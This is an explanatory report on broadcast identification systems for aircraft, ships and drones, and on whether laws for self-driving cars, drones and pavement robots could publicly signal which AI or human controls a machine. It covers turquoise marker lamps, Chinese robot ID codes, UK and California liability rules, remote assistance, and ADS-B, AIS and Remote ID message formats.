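# Broadcast identification of AI-controlled drones, vehicles and robots: lessons from aviation and shipping

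## What broadcast identification is and what it would mean for AI-controlled machines

Under broadcast identification, a machine transmits its identity and position by radio so that any receiver in range can read them. Aircraft do this through Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and most drones through newer rules and standards that regulators call Remote ID. A similar rule for AI-controlled machines would require drones, vehicles and robots in public places to broadcast, in real time, which AI is controlling them.

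If a drone hovering over someone's garden complies with US rules, it broadcasts an identifier, its own position and the position of its control station or take-off point over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A phone with a suitable app can pick these up within moments, but it will not show a name. A government registry links the identifier to the owner, and the person in the garden has to ask the authorities to look it up. If a delivery robot stops across a wheelchair ramp, the person at the ramp gets nothing by radio, because none of the three systems covers machines on the pavement. That person can read whatever the company has painted on the robot's side and ring the number, if there is one. Neither the broadcast nor the markings show whether a human or software chose the machine's position, or which software it was.

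### Where the three systems came from

ADS-B came out of air traffic control. The equipment takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it at short intervals, along with identity and velocity. Sending is called "ADS-B Out" and receiving "ADS-B In". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its rule in 2010 to move controllers from radar to satellite-derived positions and to cope with expected traffic growth, and it gave owners until 1 January 2020 to comply. Aircraft now need ADS-B Out wherever the FAA requires a transponder, the older device that replies to radar, so a light aircraft that stays out of that airspace can legally fly without it. European regulators based their requirement on size and speed. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, it applies to aircraft on instrument flights that weigh more than 12,566 pounds or cruise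 faster than 250 knots.

AIS became a legal duty about a decade earlier. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted performance standards in 1998 and revised the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) in 2000 to require ships to carry AIS. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the duty covers ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. All of them had to comply by the end of 2004. Ships exchange identity, position, course and speed, and coastal authorities use the same signals to monitor traffic. Small commercial vessels and cruising yachts have no such duty, according to *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, a guide from the British yachting body RYA, though some countries go further than the convention.

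Both systems were designed mainly to keep craft apart, with some state oversight as a secondary purpose, rather than to inform the public. But hobbyists can receive the same signals as ships, and people soon put the data online. In December 2004, the month of the carriage deadline, the IMO's safety committee condemned the "regrettable publication" of ship data on the web and urged governments to discourage anyone who passed the data on for that purpose. Ship-tracking sites flourished anyway. In aviation, Albright, who writes a reference site for pilots, was complaining by 2020 that owners could no longer hide a tail number from tracking programs. Public accountability was a by-product of safety equipment. This probably helped it survive, because crews benefit from leaving the transmitter on, which makes other craft less likely to hit them. A delivery robot's owner has much less to gain from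 being visible.

Remote ID was intended to provide accountability from the start. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) described it as a "digital license plate" and explained that an officer looking at a drone overhead cannot connect it with anybody, because the person flying is not on board and a small drone's registration mark is legible only from close up. US operators have had to comply since 16 September 2023. They can fly a drone with the function built in, attach an add-on module, or keep the drone within sight inside a designated area where broadcasting is not required. Under Part 89 of Title 14 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, "the person manipulating the flight controls" must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops in flight.

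Other countries have adopted much the same design on their own timetables. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, required Remote ID from 20 June 2022, and its registration rule covers drones of 100 grams or more flown outdoors. MLIT says owners who registered in the six months before that date were exempt from the equipment requirement. In the United Kingdom, the Remote ID requirement began on 1 January 2026 for most new class-marked drones and extends to nearly all other drones and model aircraft on 1 January 2028. The CAA, the British aviation regulator, shares the operator's details only with organisations it authorises. The European Union has a similar system called "direct remote identification". *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022), a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes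 an EU standard under which a drone broadcasts its operator's registration number and its own serial number.

Two of the FAA's choices matter for any scheme covering large numbers of robots. First, it barred most drones from using ADS-B, because the expected numbers could saturate the frequencies and keep ground receivers from detecting crewed aircraft. A new population of machines may therefore need its own channel, even if the existing one works well. Second, the FAA dropped network identification, in which a machine reports over the internet to a service that answers queries. It had proposed this alongside broadcasting in December 2019 and received about 53,000 comments on the whole proposal, many of them from hobby flyers. Commenters objected to the network requirement and pointed out technical problems that the agency admitted it had not foreseen. The estimated net cost over ten years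 fell from about $582 million to about $227 million with broadcast alone and an add-on module for older drones.

Commercial drone companies told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that broadcast signals were not enough for advanced operations such as traffic management, according to GAO's *Drones* (2024). In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a path to networked data.

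### The chain from identifier to response

A transmitted number does nothing by itself. For the neighbour with the drone overhead to get anywhere, six things have to work in order:

1. **Identifier:** the maker gives the drone a serial number.
2. **Registry:** the owner files that number with the regulator, along with a name and address.
3. **Transmitter:** the drone broadcasts the number and its position throughout the flight.
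4. **Receiver:** the neighbour's phone picks up the signal.
5. **Look-up:** somebody with access to the registry matches the number to the owner.
6. **Response:** somebody acts on the answer, by calling the owner, sending an officer, issuing a fine, or deciding that the flight is lawful and leaving it alone.

Card and colleagues set two goals for the accountability version. Members of the public should be able to record an opaque identifier and report it, and authorities should be able to use that identifier to find the drone and its operator. The technical standard behind most Remote ID work covers only the delivery of the identifier to the observer. It leaves open how registries are filled and queried. The possible effects of such a gap were visible in the United States, where GAO reported, nine months after the operating duty took effect, that the police agencies it had contacted knew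 little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA has since built a look-up interface for authorised users.

Identification is also less useful when coverage is incomplete. Card and colleagues say a licence-plate system would be worth close to nothing if only 90 percent of cars displayed plates. This seems too strong, because pedestrians could still report most bad drivers, and a missing plate would be a reason to stop a car. But the drivers without plates would presumably include a good share of the people the police most want to find, and the same would go for robots.

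How reliable a system must be also depends on its purpose. Aviation standards bodies generally require more reliability from equipment that prevents collisions than from equipment that helps to trace an offender afterwards, and the committee behind the drone standard excluded collision avoidance from its scope for that reason. The CAA likewise treats Remote ID as a separate system, with a different purpose, from the ADS-B-type signals that make aircraft visible to each other. A scheme for naming the AI in a pavement robot would be used for tracing. It could tolerate an occasional lost message, which air traffic control cannot, and nobody should rely on it to prevent collisions between robots.

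### Public, in real time, and naming the AI

A rule that machines announce their AI contains three demands, and a government could adopt any one of them without the others.

One requirement is that the identification be public. If a delivery company streamed its robots' identities only to the police, that would be live identification, but it would do little for the person at the ramp, who would have to persuade an officer to take an interest. The existing systems are only partly public. Anyone may receive the identifier, but for drones, only the authorities can look up the name linked to it.

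Broadcast identification must also happen in real time. This is clearly necessary for a drone a hundred metres away, because nobody can read a label at that distance. The need is less obvious for a robot within arm's reach, because a printed code would identify it just as well and be far cheaper. At that range, radio is worth its cost only for information that changes, such as the machine's position or its controller, meaning whatever is choosing its actions at a given moment. If on-board software hands control to a remote human while the robot is halfway down the street, a sticker naming the software is wrong from then on.

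Only the remaining demand, that the broadcast identify the AI, is new. One company might build a robot that a second company runs and a third company's model steers, with a remote worker taking over when it gets stuck. The operator, the person or organisation legally responsible for running the machine, is the second company. The controller is either the model or the remote worker, whichever is steering at the time. **ADS-B, AIS and Remote ID do not identify the controller in this sense.** They identify the craft, and a registry links the craft to an owner or operator. Remote ID comes closest, because a drone with the function built in also transmits the position of its control station, where the FAA expects a human to be. But a drone flown by hand and a drone following a programmed route send the same kinds of information. Card and colleagues noted in 2022 that drones could fly between waypoints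 autonomously and that "stronger autonomy is coming".

It may not matter if a broadcast does not name the AI in control, since a licence plate does not name the driver either, and the owner can be held responsible whoever was driving. However, Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee responsible for a registry of humanoid robots that China is setting up, told 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that after an accident it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect without a trustworthy real-time record. The same model may also run in machines belonging to many owners, in which case a fault in it would look like a series of unrelated incidents. Both are good reasons to record which AI was in control, but weaker reasons to broadcast it, since an investigator could get the same facts from a log.

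### Whether any law already names the AI

China has come nearest, with a permanent 29-character code for each humanoid robot. The industry ministry's standards committee launched the platform that assigns the codes in May 2026, and by early June it had covered more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) described a passer-by scanning a robot with a phone to see its manufacturer, model and production date. Such scans may not yet have been possible, because a city notice published a week later, Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), still described the "ID cards" as a future step.

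In November the ministry proposed extending the idea to robots of every kind, with comments due by 5 December 2026, as IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) reported. The draft would have manufacturers put a code on every robot before it leaves the factory, in human-readable, machine-readable and digitally stored forms. According to 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a financial news report, the code must contain a maker code, a product description, a serial number and an "other" part, stay the same for the robot's whole life, and be impossible to alter or erase.

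Because the code is permanently fixed at the factory, it can be used to trace a machine but not to identify the AI running it. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, point out that AI models and the software around them change over days or weeks, while robots and vehicles stay in service for years. They call for identities that make such agents accountable, but this is a design proposal with no legal force. The Chinese system may hold information about the AI elsewhere. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the platform logs each robot's AI training history. That record is in a database, however, and a bystander who scans the robot would not necessarily see it.

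Rules on disclosing AI, unlike rules on identifying machines, only require people to be told that an AI is present. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, obliges companies to design chatbots and voice assistants so that users know they are talking to a machine, according to IT之家's *欧盟AI新规来了，聊天机器人必须亮明身份* (2026). This duty is owed to the person in the conversation and probably does not cover someone whose ramp a silent robot has blocked. China proposed in December 2026 that humanoid robots regularly remind their users that they are not human, according to Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026), which cites a BBC report. Neither measure, as reported, requires disclosing which AI it is.

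The nearest precedents either identify the machine or disclose that an AI is involved, but none does both in a live public signal. The specialised rules for autonomous ships, driverless road vehicles and long-range drones may already require such a signal, or could be amended to require one. The technical obstacles are smaller. Card and colleagues note that their drone protocol could verifiably identify other kinds of registered things reported to be in a particular place.

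## What the public can learn today about who or what is driving

The specialised rules for driverless cars, pavement robots and long-range drones give outsiders some information about who or what is driving, but they do not require a live signal that identifies the AI. A lamp may show that a car is driving itself, a sticker gives the name of a robot's owner, and British law will make a particular company answerable for how each self-driving car behaves. Much of this information reaches police or regulators rather than the person standing next to the machine, and some arrives only after something has gone wrong.

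### Turquoise lamps

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the system helps with steering and speed, but a human watches the road and remains the driver. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and the human must take over when alerted. Levels 4 and 5 don't need a human ready to take over. Level 2 and Level 3 cars look alike from the pavement, even though playing a video game at the wheel may be illegal in a Level 2 car and legal in a Level 3 car.

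Officials have discussed an outside signal for self-driving cars for about as long as they have written rules for them. Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, recalls that Bruce Breslow, the head of Nevada's motor vehicle department, was calling it the "Bresbulb" in 2011. The main specification is SAE J3134, a recommended practice that is not binding until a regulator adopts it. The current revision, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines on how the lamps should perform and when they should switch on and off. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued the first version in May 2019. The lamps would be turquoise, which Mercedes-Benz favours because drivers are less likely to confuse it with the colours already used on vehicles.

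California's experimental permit allows the lamps only on test cars that Mercedes-Benz owns, with a company employee in the driver's seat, according to *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), a California Highway Patrol bulletin for officers. The lamps must stay off unless the company's Level 3 system, DRIVE PILOT, is engaged, except during static tests and demonstrations. The permit's stated purpose is to study how other road users react. The bulletin also states that while the system is driving, the person in the seat is not legally a driver and is exempt from several provisions of the vehicle code. An officer who sees lit lamps and a person looking at a screen therefore has less reason to stop the car. Nevada has approved the lamps for production cars, starting with model year 2026.

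A national US rule may follow. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, proposed letting manufacturers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps that switch on and off together. They would light only when the automated system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. NHTSA took comments until 25 November. The lamps would be optional because the agency lacked the information to justify requiring them, and it has not quantified any safety benefit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*.

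Making the lamps optional weakens the signal considerably. If every self-driving car had to carry them, a pedestrian who saw a car with no lamps lit could infer that a human was responsible for watching the road. Under the US proposal, a driverless car without lamps would still be legal, so a pedestrian could tell who or what was driving only when the lamps were lit.

Even a lit lamp is useful only if cars that cannot drive themselves do not have one. In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith found turquoise lights on cars from more than one manufacturer, all with only Level 2 features. Smith worried about a police officer or cyclist who sees such a car and wonders whether the person inside should be paying attention. If Level 2 cars can show the same colour, the observer cannot tell from the light.

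China's experience supports this. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) dates the country's blue exterior lights to 2022, and the news site Huanqiu reports that most cars on sale there are Level 2. Industry sources told Huanqiu that some drivers thought a lit light meant the carmaker was responsible. But guiding cases published by the Supreme People's Court in February 2026 make clear that a driver who switches on assistance is still legally the driver.

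The government has since barred the blue lights from newly certified passenger cars, starting on 27 July 2026. The formal reason was that blue did not comply with the mandatory lighting standard, according to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026). There were also complaints that the lights caused glare at night, and Internet Info Agency's *National Auto Standards Committee Proposes Regulating "Blue Lights" to Enhance Road Safety* (2026) reported that other drivers were more likely to tailgate or cut in on cars fitted with them. If that is right, announcing automation puts a car at a disadvantage, perhaps because people expect software to give way. The same could happen to a robot that announces its AI on a crowded pavement.

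In October the industry ministry proposed a replacement. 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026) reports that the draft standard reserves a blue-green colour for systems at Level 3 and above and forbids the lamps on cars without such a system. The lamps would have to come on automatically when the system takes over and go off when it disengages. 刘's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标！L3级及以上自动驾驶拟启用蓝绿色标志灯* (2026) reports that the driver would have no switch for them. The proposed start date is 1 January 2028, and comments are open until 19 December 2026. It is unclear whether every Level 3 car would have to carry the lamps, because the phrase 刘 reports combines "should" with a term for optional equipment.

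Wang Yu, the secretary-general of an industry association, told Liu's newspaper in August that the lamp should light only when legal responsibility changes hands. This seems the right principle for any signal about the controller, because it gives observers something to act on, unlike a lamp that only advertises a feature.

The Chinese draft also prohibits lamps, other than illuminated badges, from displaying text, so a carmaker could not use those lamps to name the driving software. Beijing and Chongqing issue special number plates for Level 3 cars in their trials, but a plate can show only that a car can drive itself, so the lamp is still needed to show whether it is doing so.

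There is no settled international rule. According to Smith, the United Nations' Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems give other road users clear information about their status and intention. The UN body that harmonises vehicle regulations was still considering the subject when Smith wrote. Evidence on whether marker lamps help is thin. *ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on Mercedes-Benz's field tests and customer studies, reports high interest and positive feedback, but customers' approval doesn't show that the lamps help pedestrians decide whether to step into the road.

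Turquoise lamps are still the closest thing today to a live public signal of who or what is driving, because they change as soon as control passes between the human and the automated system. They show only whether the automated system is driving, so two cars running unrelated software would look identical.

### Labels on pavement robots

US state laws usually call delivery robots "personal delivery devices". Virginia, which in 2017 became the first state to pass a law on them, requires each one to carry its owner's name and contact details and a unique number. Texas has a similar requirement, and cities that issue permits for robots can add their own conditions.

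For the person at the blocked wheelchair ramp, such a label is better than anything the drone rules offer, because it immediately gives the name of a company. But a blind pedestrian cannot read it, nobody can read it from across the street, and the requirement to print a telephone number does not oblige anyone to answer calls.

The label also stays the same whoever is steering. Virginia's definition of an operator includes companies that directly control the robot and those that only monitor its navigation, so the same sticker is correct whether the robot chooses its own path or a worker drives it from an office. A company with hundreds of identical robots can use the unit number and the time of an incident to find the right log, which may show what was in control. But a bystander has to rely on the company to check the log and report the result honestly. China's permanent robot codes would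 have the same limit.

### California's notices to manufacturers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after what they described as an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. AB 1777, which the state legislature approved in 2024 with a start date of 1 July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule with its automated system engaged. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

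The notice links a specific driving incident to the company that built the system, which an ordinary traffic ticket could not do. The company and the regulator receive it, but the pedestrian who jumped out of the way does not. The statute sets no fine for a notice, so its effect depends on how the department uses the record, for instance when it reviews a company's permit. It is unclear how often officers have used the power in its first five months.

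The condition that the automated system be engaged is hard to check in practice. An empty driver's seat is good evidence of automation but not proof, because a remote human might have been driving, so an officer would have to ask the company. AB 1777 makes this easier by requiring driverless cars to have a two-way voice link, which lets emergency officials beside the car speak to a remote human. The Act gives members of the public no equivalent right.

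### Britain's responsible companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. This entity is normally expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. The Act also distinguishes two kinds of journey.

On some journeys, a "user-in-charge" sits in the vehicle and can take over. While the self-driving feature is engaged, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, though not for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle asks the person to resume driving, the immunity ends after a set period. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. This operator may be a different company from the self-driving entity, so one company could answer for a robotaxi's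 software and another for its supervision. A pavement robot might have a similar division between model and operator.

This probably helps accountability more than a lamp would. A victim could find a company that has to respond without first proving which line of code or which remote worker caused a swerve. The Act also provides for a public register of authorisations, so an outsider could in principle find out which company is responsible for a type of vehicle. But the register would not show whether the feature was on at a given moment, and a pedestrian would have to look it up afterwards. Smith notes that the Act also prohibits marketing likely to confuse people about what a vehicle's automation can do.

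Little of this is in everyday use. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to allow small passenger pilot schemes before then.

### Drones flown beyond the pilot's sight

The proposed US rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108, would also move responsibility from an individual to a company. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to open the way for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. Today's small commercial drones have a remote pilot in command. Under Part 108 a company would hold either a permit, for lower-risk flying, or a certificate, for larger or riskier operations, and would fill two named posts:

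- **Operations supervisor:** the person with overall responsibility for the company's flying being safe and lawful.
- **Flight coordinator:** the person who oversees particular flights and steps in when necessary.

Neither would need a pilot's licence, because the FAA expects the drone to fly itself and the coordinator to give it simple commands, such as to return or land. Under the proposal, software would therefore usually control the drone, while the company and its staff would bear the legal duties.

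Part 108 would require drones to use Remote ID, but not to broadcast any of this. The roles would be part of the company's arrangements with the FAA. The control station's position would be less useful than it is for a hobby drone, because the flight coordinator might be in another city and watching several aircraft. A police officer could still look up the registration. GAO reports that the FAA demonstrated an application for this to state and local police in March 2026.

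Under the draft's right-of-way provisions, crewed aircraft that transmit neither ADS-B nor an approved equivalent would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Exceptions apply near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots who can now lawfully fly without broadcasting would lose priority if they continued to do so, which is a much stronger incentive to broadcast than most identification rules provide. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in early 2026.

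As of 3 December 2026 the final rule had not appeared, so the roles and identification duties could still change. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since 10 July, and the statutory deadline was 7 December.

### Remote human assistance

Robotaxi companies employ people who help cars from a distance, and nobody on the street can tell when they are doing so. The companies generally distinguish *assistance*, where a person answers a question or suggests a route and the software decides what to do, from *remote driving*, where the person steers. Waymo said in 2024 that in confusing situations its cars can send staff a question, such as which lane to use around a closure, and that the software stays in control throughout.

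It is harder to establish how often cars request human help. The most informative figure came from Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. He said in November 2023 that humans were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban areas.

In February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines, and repeated that they guide the cars but do not drive them. Waymo then wrote to Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistance agents were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is too few people to drive the whole fleet remotely all the time, but the ratio does not show how often a car needs help or how much the help matters. Markey asked seven companies about this, and they declined to say how often their cars need help. Tesla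 told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car directly at low speed as a last resort.

Tesla's answer matters for any rule about naming the controller because it means that "a human helped" can describe quite different events. NHTSA's proposed lamps would not distinguish these events well. The lamps depend on whether the automated system is driving and whether *occupants* need to watch the road, so they would presumably stay lit while a remote worker advised the software. If the worker took over the steering, the lamps should go out, but if nobody was in the driver's seat, a pedestrian would not know why.

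The entries below describe what a bystander can learn about who or what is driving each of the main kinds of machine, assuming the machine complies with the rules where it operates.

| What is in front of the bystander | Which machine it is | Who operates it | Whether automation is on | Software version | Whether a remote human is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with turquoise lamps | Yes, from the number plate | No | Yes, while the lamps are lit | No | No |
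| Robotaxi without lamps | Yes, from the number plate | Usually, from the company's branding | No, though an empty driver's seat is a strong hint | No | No |
| Delivery robot in Virginia or Texas | Yes, from the unit number | Owner's name and contact details on the label | No | No | No |
| US drone with Remote ID | Yes, with a phone app | No, only authorised users can look it up | No | No | No, though some drones transmit the control station's position |

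## What an aircraft, ship or drone transmits

Broadcast identification messages are very small. An aircraft's ADS-B message is 14 bytes long, a ship's position report 21 bytes and a drone's Remote ID message 25 bytes. Message size and available airtime limit what a robot could broadcast about the AI controlling it.

### The 112-bit aircraft message

Most aircraft send ADS-B on 1090 MHz, a frequency they share with replies to radar. A short pattern of pulses alerts receivers, and the message follows at one bit per microsecond, so the whole transmission lasts 120 microseconds. It has five fields:

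| Field | Bits | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | A code that marks the message as ADS-B |
| Capability | 3 | The type of transponder and, in some cases, whether the aircraft is airborne |
| Address | 24 | The aircraft's identifier |
| Payload | 56 | Position, velocity, call sign or other data, with a code for which |
| Error check | 24 | A number calculated from the other 88 bits |

There are 16,777,216 possible addresses, which is plenty for aircraft but could be too few for a worldwide population of robots. An aircraft normally keeps its address for life, although a technician can reprogram the transponder.

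A 56-bit payload cannot hold everything, so the transponder sends several kinds of message in turn. In flight, it sends position and velocity about twice a second each, and the call sign every five seconds. Every message includes the address, so a receiver can tell which messages came from the same aircraft.

The designers also saved space by giving latitude and longitude only 17 bits each, too few to specify a point anywhere on Earth to within a few metres. The transponder therefore alternates between two slightly different grids and sends only the aircraft's position within a grid cell. Suppose an aircraft is at point 11 on a line numbered 0 to 15. With cells 4 long, it is 3 steps into a cell, so it could be at 3, 7, 11 or 15. With cells 5 long, it is 1 step in, so it could be at 1, 6 or 11, and only 11 fits both. A receiver picking up an aircraft for the first time needs one message from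 each grid, or a rough idea of where the aircraft is, to plot its position.

Receivers use the last 24 bits to detect transmission errors. The transponder treats the first 88 bits as a binary number, divides it by a fixed number using simplified arithmetic, and appends the remainder. A receiver divides all 112 bits by the same number, and any remainder other than zero means that noise or another signal has damaged the message. The check can't detect false information, because the method is public and somebody who invents an aircraft can calculate a valid remainder for its messages.

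The US rule, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* (eCFR), lists 19 elements an aircraft must broadcast. The pilot has to enter only four of them: the code assigned by air traffic control, the call sign, any emergency, and "ident", a signal that helps a controller pick out the aircraft on a screen. The aircraft must transmit its position within two seconds of measuring it, and at least once a second while flying or taxiing.

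Five of the 19 elements describe how reliable other elements are. One gives the accuracy of the position, which must be better than 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 metres), and another gives the probability that a malfunction on board causes false information. No such element describes the reliability of the call sign.

ADS-B can transmit some limited information about what is controlling an aircraft. Its list of aircraft categories includes unmanned aircraft, and one type of message has a one-bit flag for whether the autopilot is engaged. The US rule does not require this flag, and the flag does not identify the autopilot.

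Signals at this frequency travel in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth sets the maximum range. A receiver at ground level with a clear horizon could pick up an airliner flying at 10 kilometres from about 350 kilometres away, but a light aircraft at 300 metres from only about 60 kilometres away. Hills, buildings and weak transmitters reduce these distances.

### The ship's two messages

ITU, the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, sets the technical standard for AIS in *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026). The standard's position report contains 168 bits. The ship's nine-digit identity number takes 30 bits, and latitude and longitude together take 55. Most of the rest give speed, course, heading, rate of turn, the time of the position fix and a navigational status such as "under way" or "at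 anchor".

Many fields reserve a value for missing data. A latitude of 91 degrees, which does not exist, means that the position is unavailable, so a receiver cannot mistake a ship with a failed sensor for one on the equator. The time field has special values for positions entered by hand and for those estimated from earlier movement. A field about AI would likewise need separate values for "unknown" and "no AI".

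A large ship transmits every three minutes when anchored or moored. Under way, it transmits every 10 seconds below 14 knots, every 6 seconds between 14 and 23 knots, and every 2 seconds above 23 knots. Below 23 knots, it transmits more often while turning.

A separate message of 424 bits goes out every six minutes, or whenever somebody changes the data. It gives the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions, draught (how deep it sits in the water), destination and expected arrival time, along with a permanent ship number. The name and destination are readable text of 20 characters each, and together they take up 240 bits, more than half the message.

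The U.S. Coast Guard's *Data Broadcasted from Each AIS Station Type*, which follows the previous edition of the standard, shows the source of each field. The AIS equipment generates position, course and speed, and other instruments supply heading and rate of turn. People enter nearly everything else by hand, including the identity number and navigational status.

Neither message has a field for who or what is steering. The navigational status "not under command" means only that the ship cannot manoeuvre as the collision rules require. ITU has kept three unused status codes and two spare bits in the position report, enough for a simple statement about the controller. But crews might not see it for years. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automatic Identification System Static Data Encoding Guide* (2026) warns that new ship-type codes may appear as "reserved" on older equipment, or not at all.

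Large ships transmit at 12.5 watts, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)*. At that power, the horizon usually limits the range. Two ships with antennas 30 metres above the water lose line of sight between them at about 39 kilometres (21 nautical miles), though the signal often bends a little past the horizon.

### The drone's 25-byte messages

Remote ID has the least space relative to what it must send, because its designers wanted ordinary phones to receive it. Card and colleagues explain that the short Bluetooth 4 packets which phones can pick up without pairing hold 31 bytes, of which 25 remain for the drone's message. Information therefore has to be spread over several types of message:

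- **Basic ID:** an identifier of up to 20 bytes.
- **Location:** the drone's position and movement.
- **System:** the position of the pilot or control station.
- **Operator ID:** the owner's registration number, which European rules require.
- **Self-ID:** optional free text.
- **Authentication:** optional data for proving who sent the messages, split across several packets because conventional signatures are too long for one.

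US rules require a drone with built-in Remote ID to transmit a serial number or session identifier, the positions and altitudes of the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time of the position measurement, and whether there is an emergency, according to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026). The technical standard requires the location at least once a second and unchanging data at least every three seconds, but the FAA requires everything once a second.

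The location message does not include the drone's identifier. A phone has to match the location to the identifier by the transmitter's radio address, but Card and colleagues point out that the drone may change that address at random and that some phones hide it from apps. Aircraft and ships avoid this problem because their identifiers are short enough to repeat in every message. Newer Bluetooth and Wi-Fi packets avoid it by carrying several messages together. Anyone designing an identifier for robots should probably start by making it short enough to repeat in every message.

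Software on the drone usually fills in and sends the messages automatically. The free-text message is an exception, which an operator could already use to state that an AI is flying. But it is optional, and the standard provides no way to check its content.

The range of Remote ID is harder to state than that of AIS. Webb and colleagues' formula for open air gives about a kilometre, assuming a 10-milliwatt transmitter and a phone that can read a signal of one trillionth of a watt. Card and colleagues expect buildings, foliage, small antennas and other transmitters to make these links slow and unreliable, so a few hundred metres seems more realistic for Bluetooth 4 on open ground, and less on a street.

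### Typed fields and measured fields

Some fields stay fixed from the day of manufacture or installation, some depend on a person updating them, and some come from instruments:

| Machine | Fixed in advance | Entered during use | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Address, dimensions, category | Call sign, air traffic control code, emergency, "ident" | Position, altitude, velocity |
| Ship | Identity number, name, type, dimensions | Destination, arrival time, draught, navigational status | Position, speed, course, heading, rate of turn |
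| Drone | Serial number, operator number where required | Free text, if used | Position, altitude, velocity, time |

When a satellite-navigation receiver fails, position, speed and course can all be wrong at once. A nearby station receiving the broadcast often has some chance of detecting the failure, because the position jumps or the equipment reports poor accuracy. Errors in typed entries are harder to detect. A wrong destination, for example, looks as plausible as the right one and stays in the broadcast until somebody corrects it.

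The U.S. Coast Guard reminds crews in its guide to enter draught in metres and arrival times in universal time, presumably because some use feet and local time. If a crew entered a draught of 20 feet as "20", the ship would appear to need 20 metres of water, more than three times the true figure.

An error in the typed data can also spoil the measured data. The ship reports the position of its antenna, so a display needs the typed distances from the antenna to the bow, stern and sides to draw the hull in the right place. The navigational status affects how often the ship transmits. A ship that ties up with its status still at "under way" reports every 10 seconds instead of every three minutes. One that leaves port with its status still at "moored" reports every 10 seconds at 20 knots, when it should report every 6.

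A robot's AI identifier could easily end up being typed in by hand. If a technician enters it at installation, it will be wrong as soon as the AI model changes. It would be safer for the control software to fill in the identifier at start-up and at every handover, much as a navigation receiver fills in the position. This would prevent errors from forgotten updates, but it wouldn't stop a company from deliberately entering a false identifier.

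### How each system shares its channel

Each aircraft's transponder transmits on its own timer, without taking turns with others. The intervals vary slightly at random so that messages from the same two aircraft do not keep colliding. If a message is lost, another follows within about half a second.

Ships take turns transmitting. AIS has two main channels, each divided into 2,250 slots per minute, and each slot lasts about 27 milliseconds. A position report fits in one slot, and the message with the ship's name and destination takes two. When the equipment comes on, it listens for a minute and maps which slots other stations are using. It then picks at random among suitable slots, and part of each position report indicates which slots it will use next. There is no central scheduler, but the ships need a common clock, which they normally get from satellite navigation.

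The first edition of the ITU standard, in 1998, called for a capacity of at least 2,000 reports a minute. The two channels now have 4,500 slots a minute. A ship that reports every 10 seconds uses a little over six slots a minute, including its share of the longer message, so about 710 ships would fill both channels. If every ship reported every 2 seconds, fewer than 150 would fill them.

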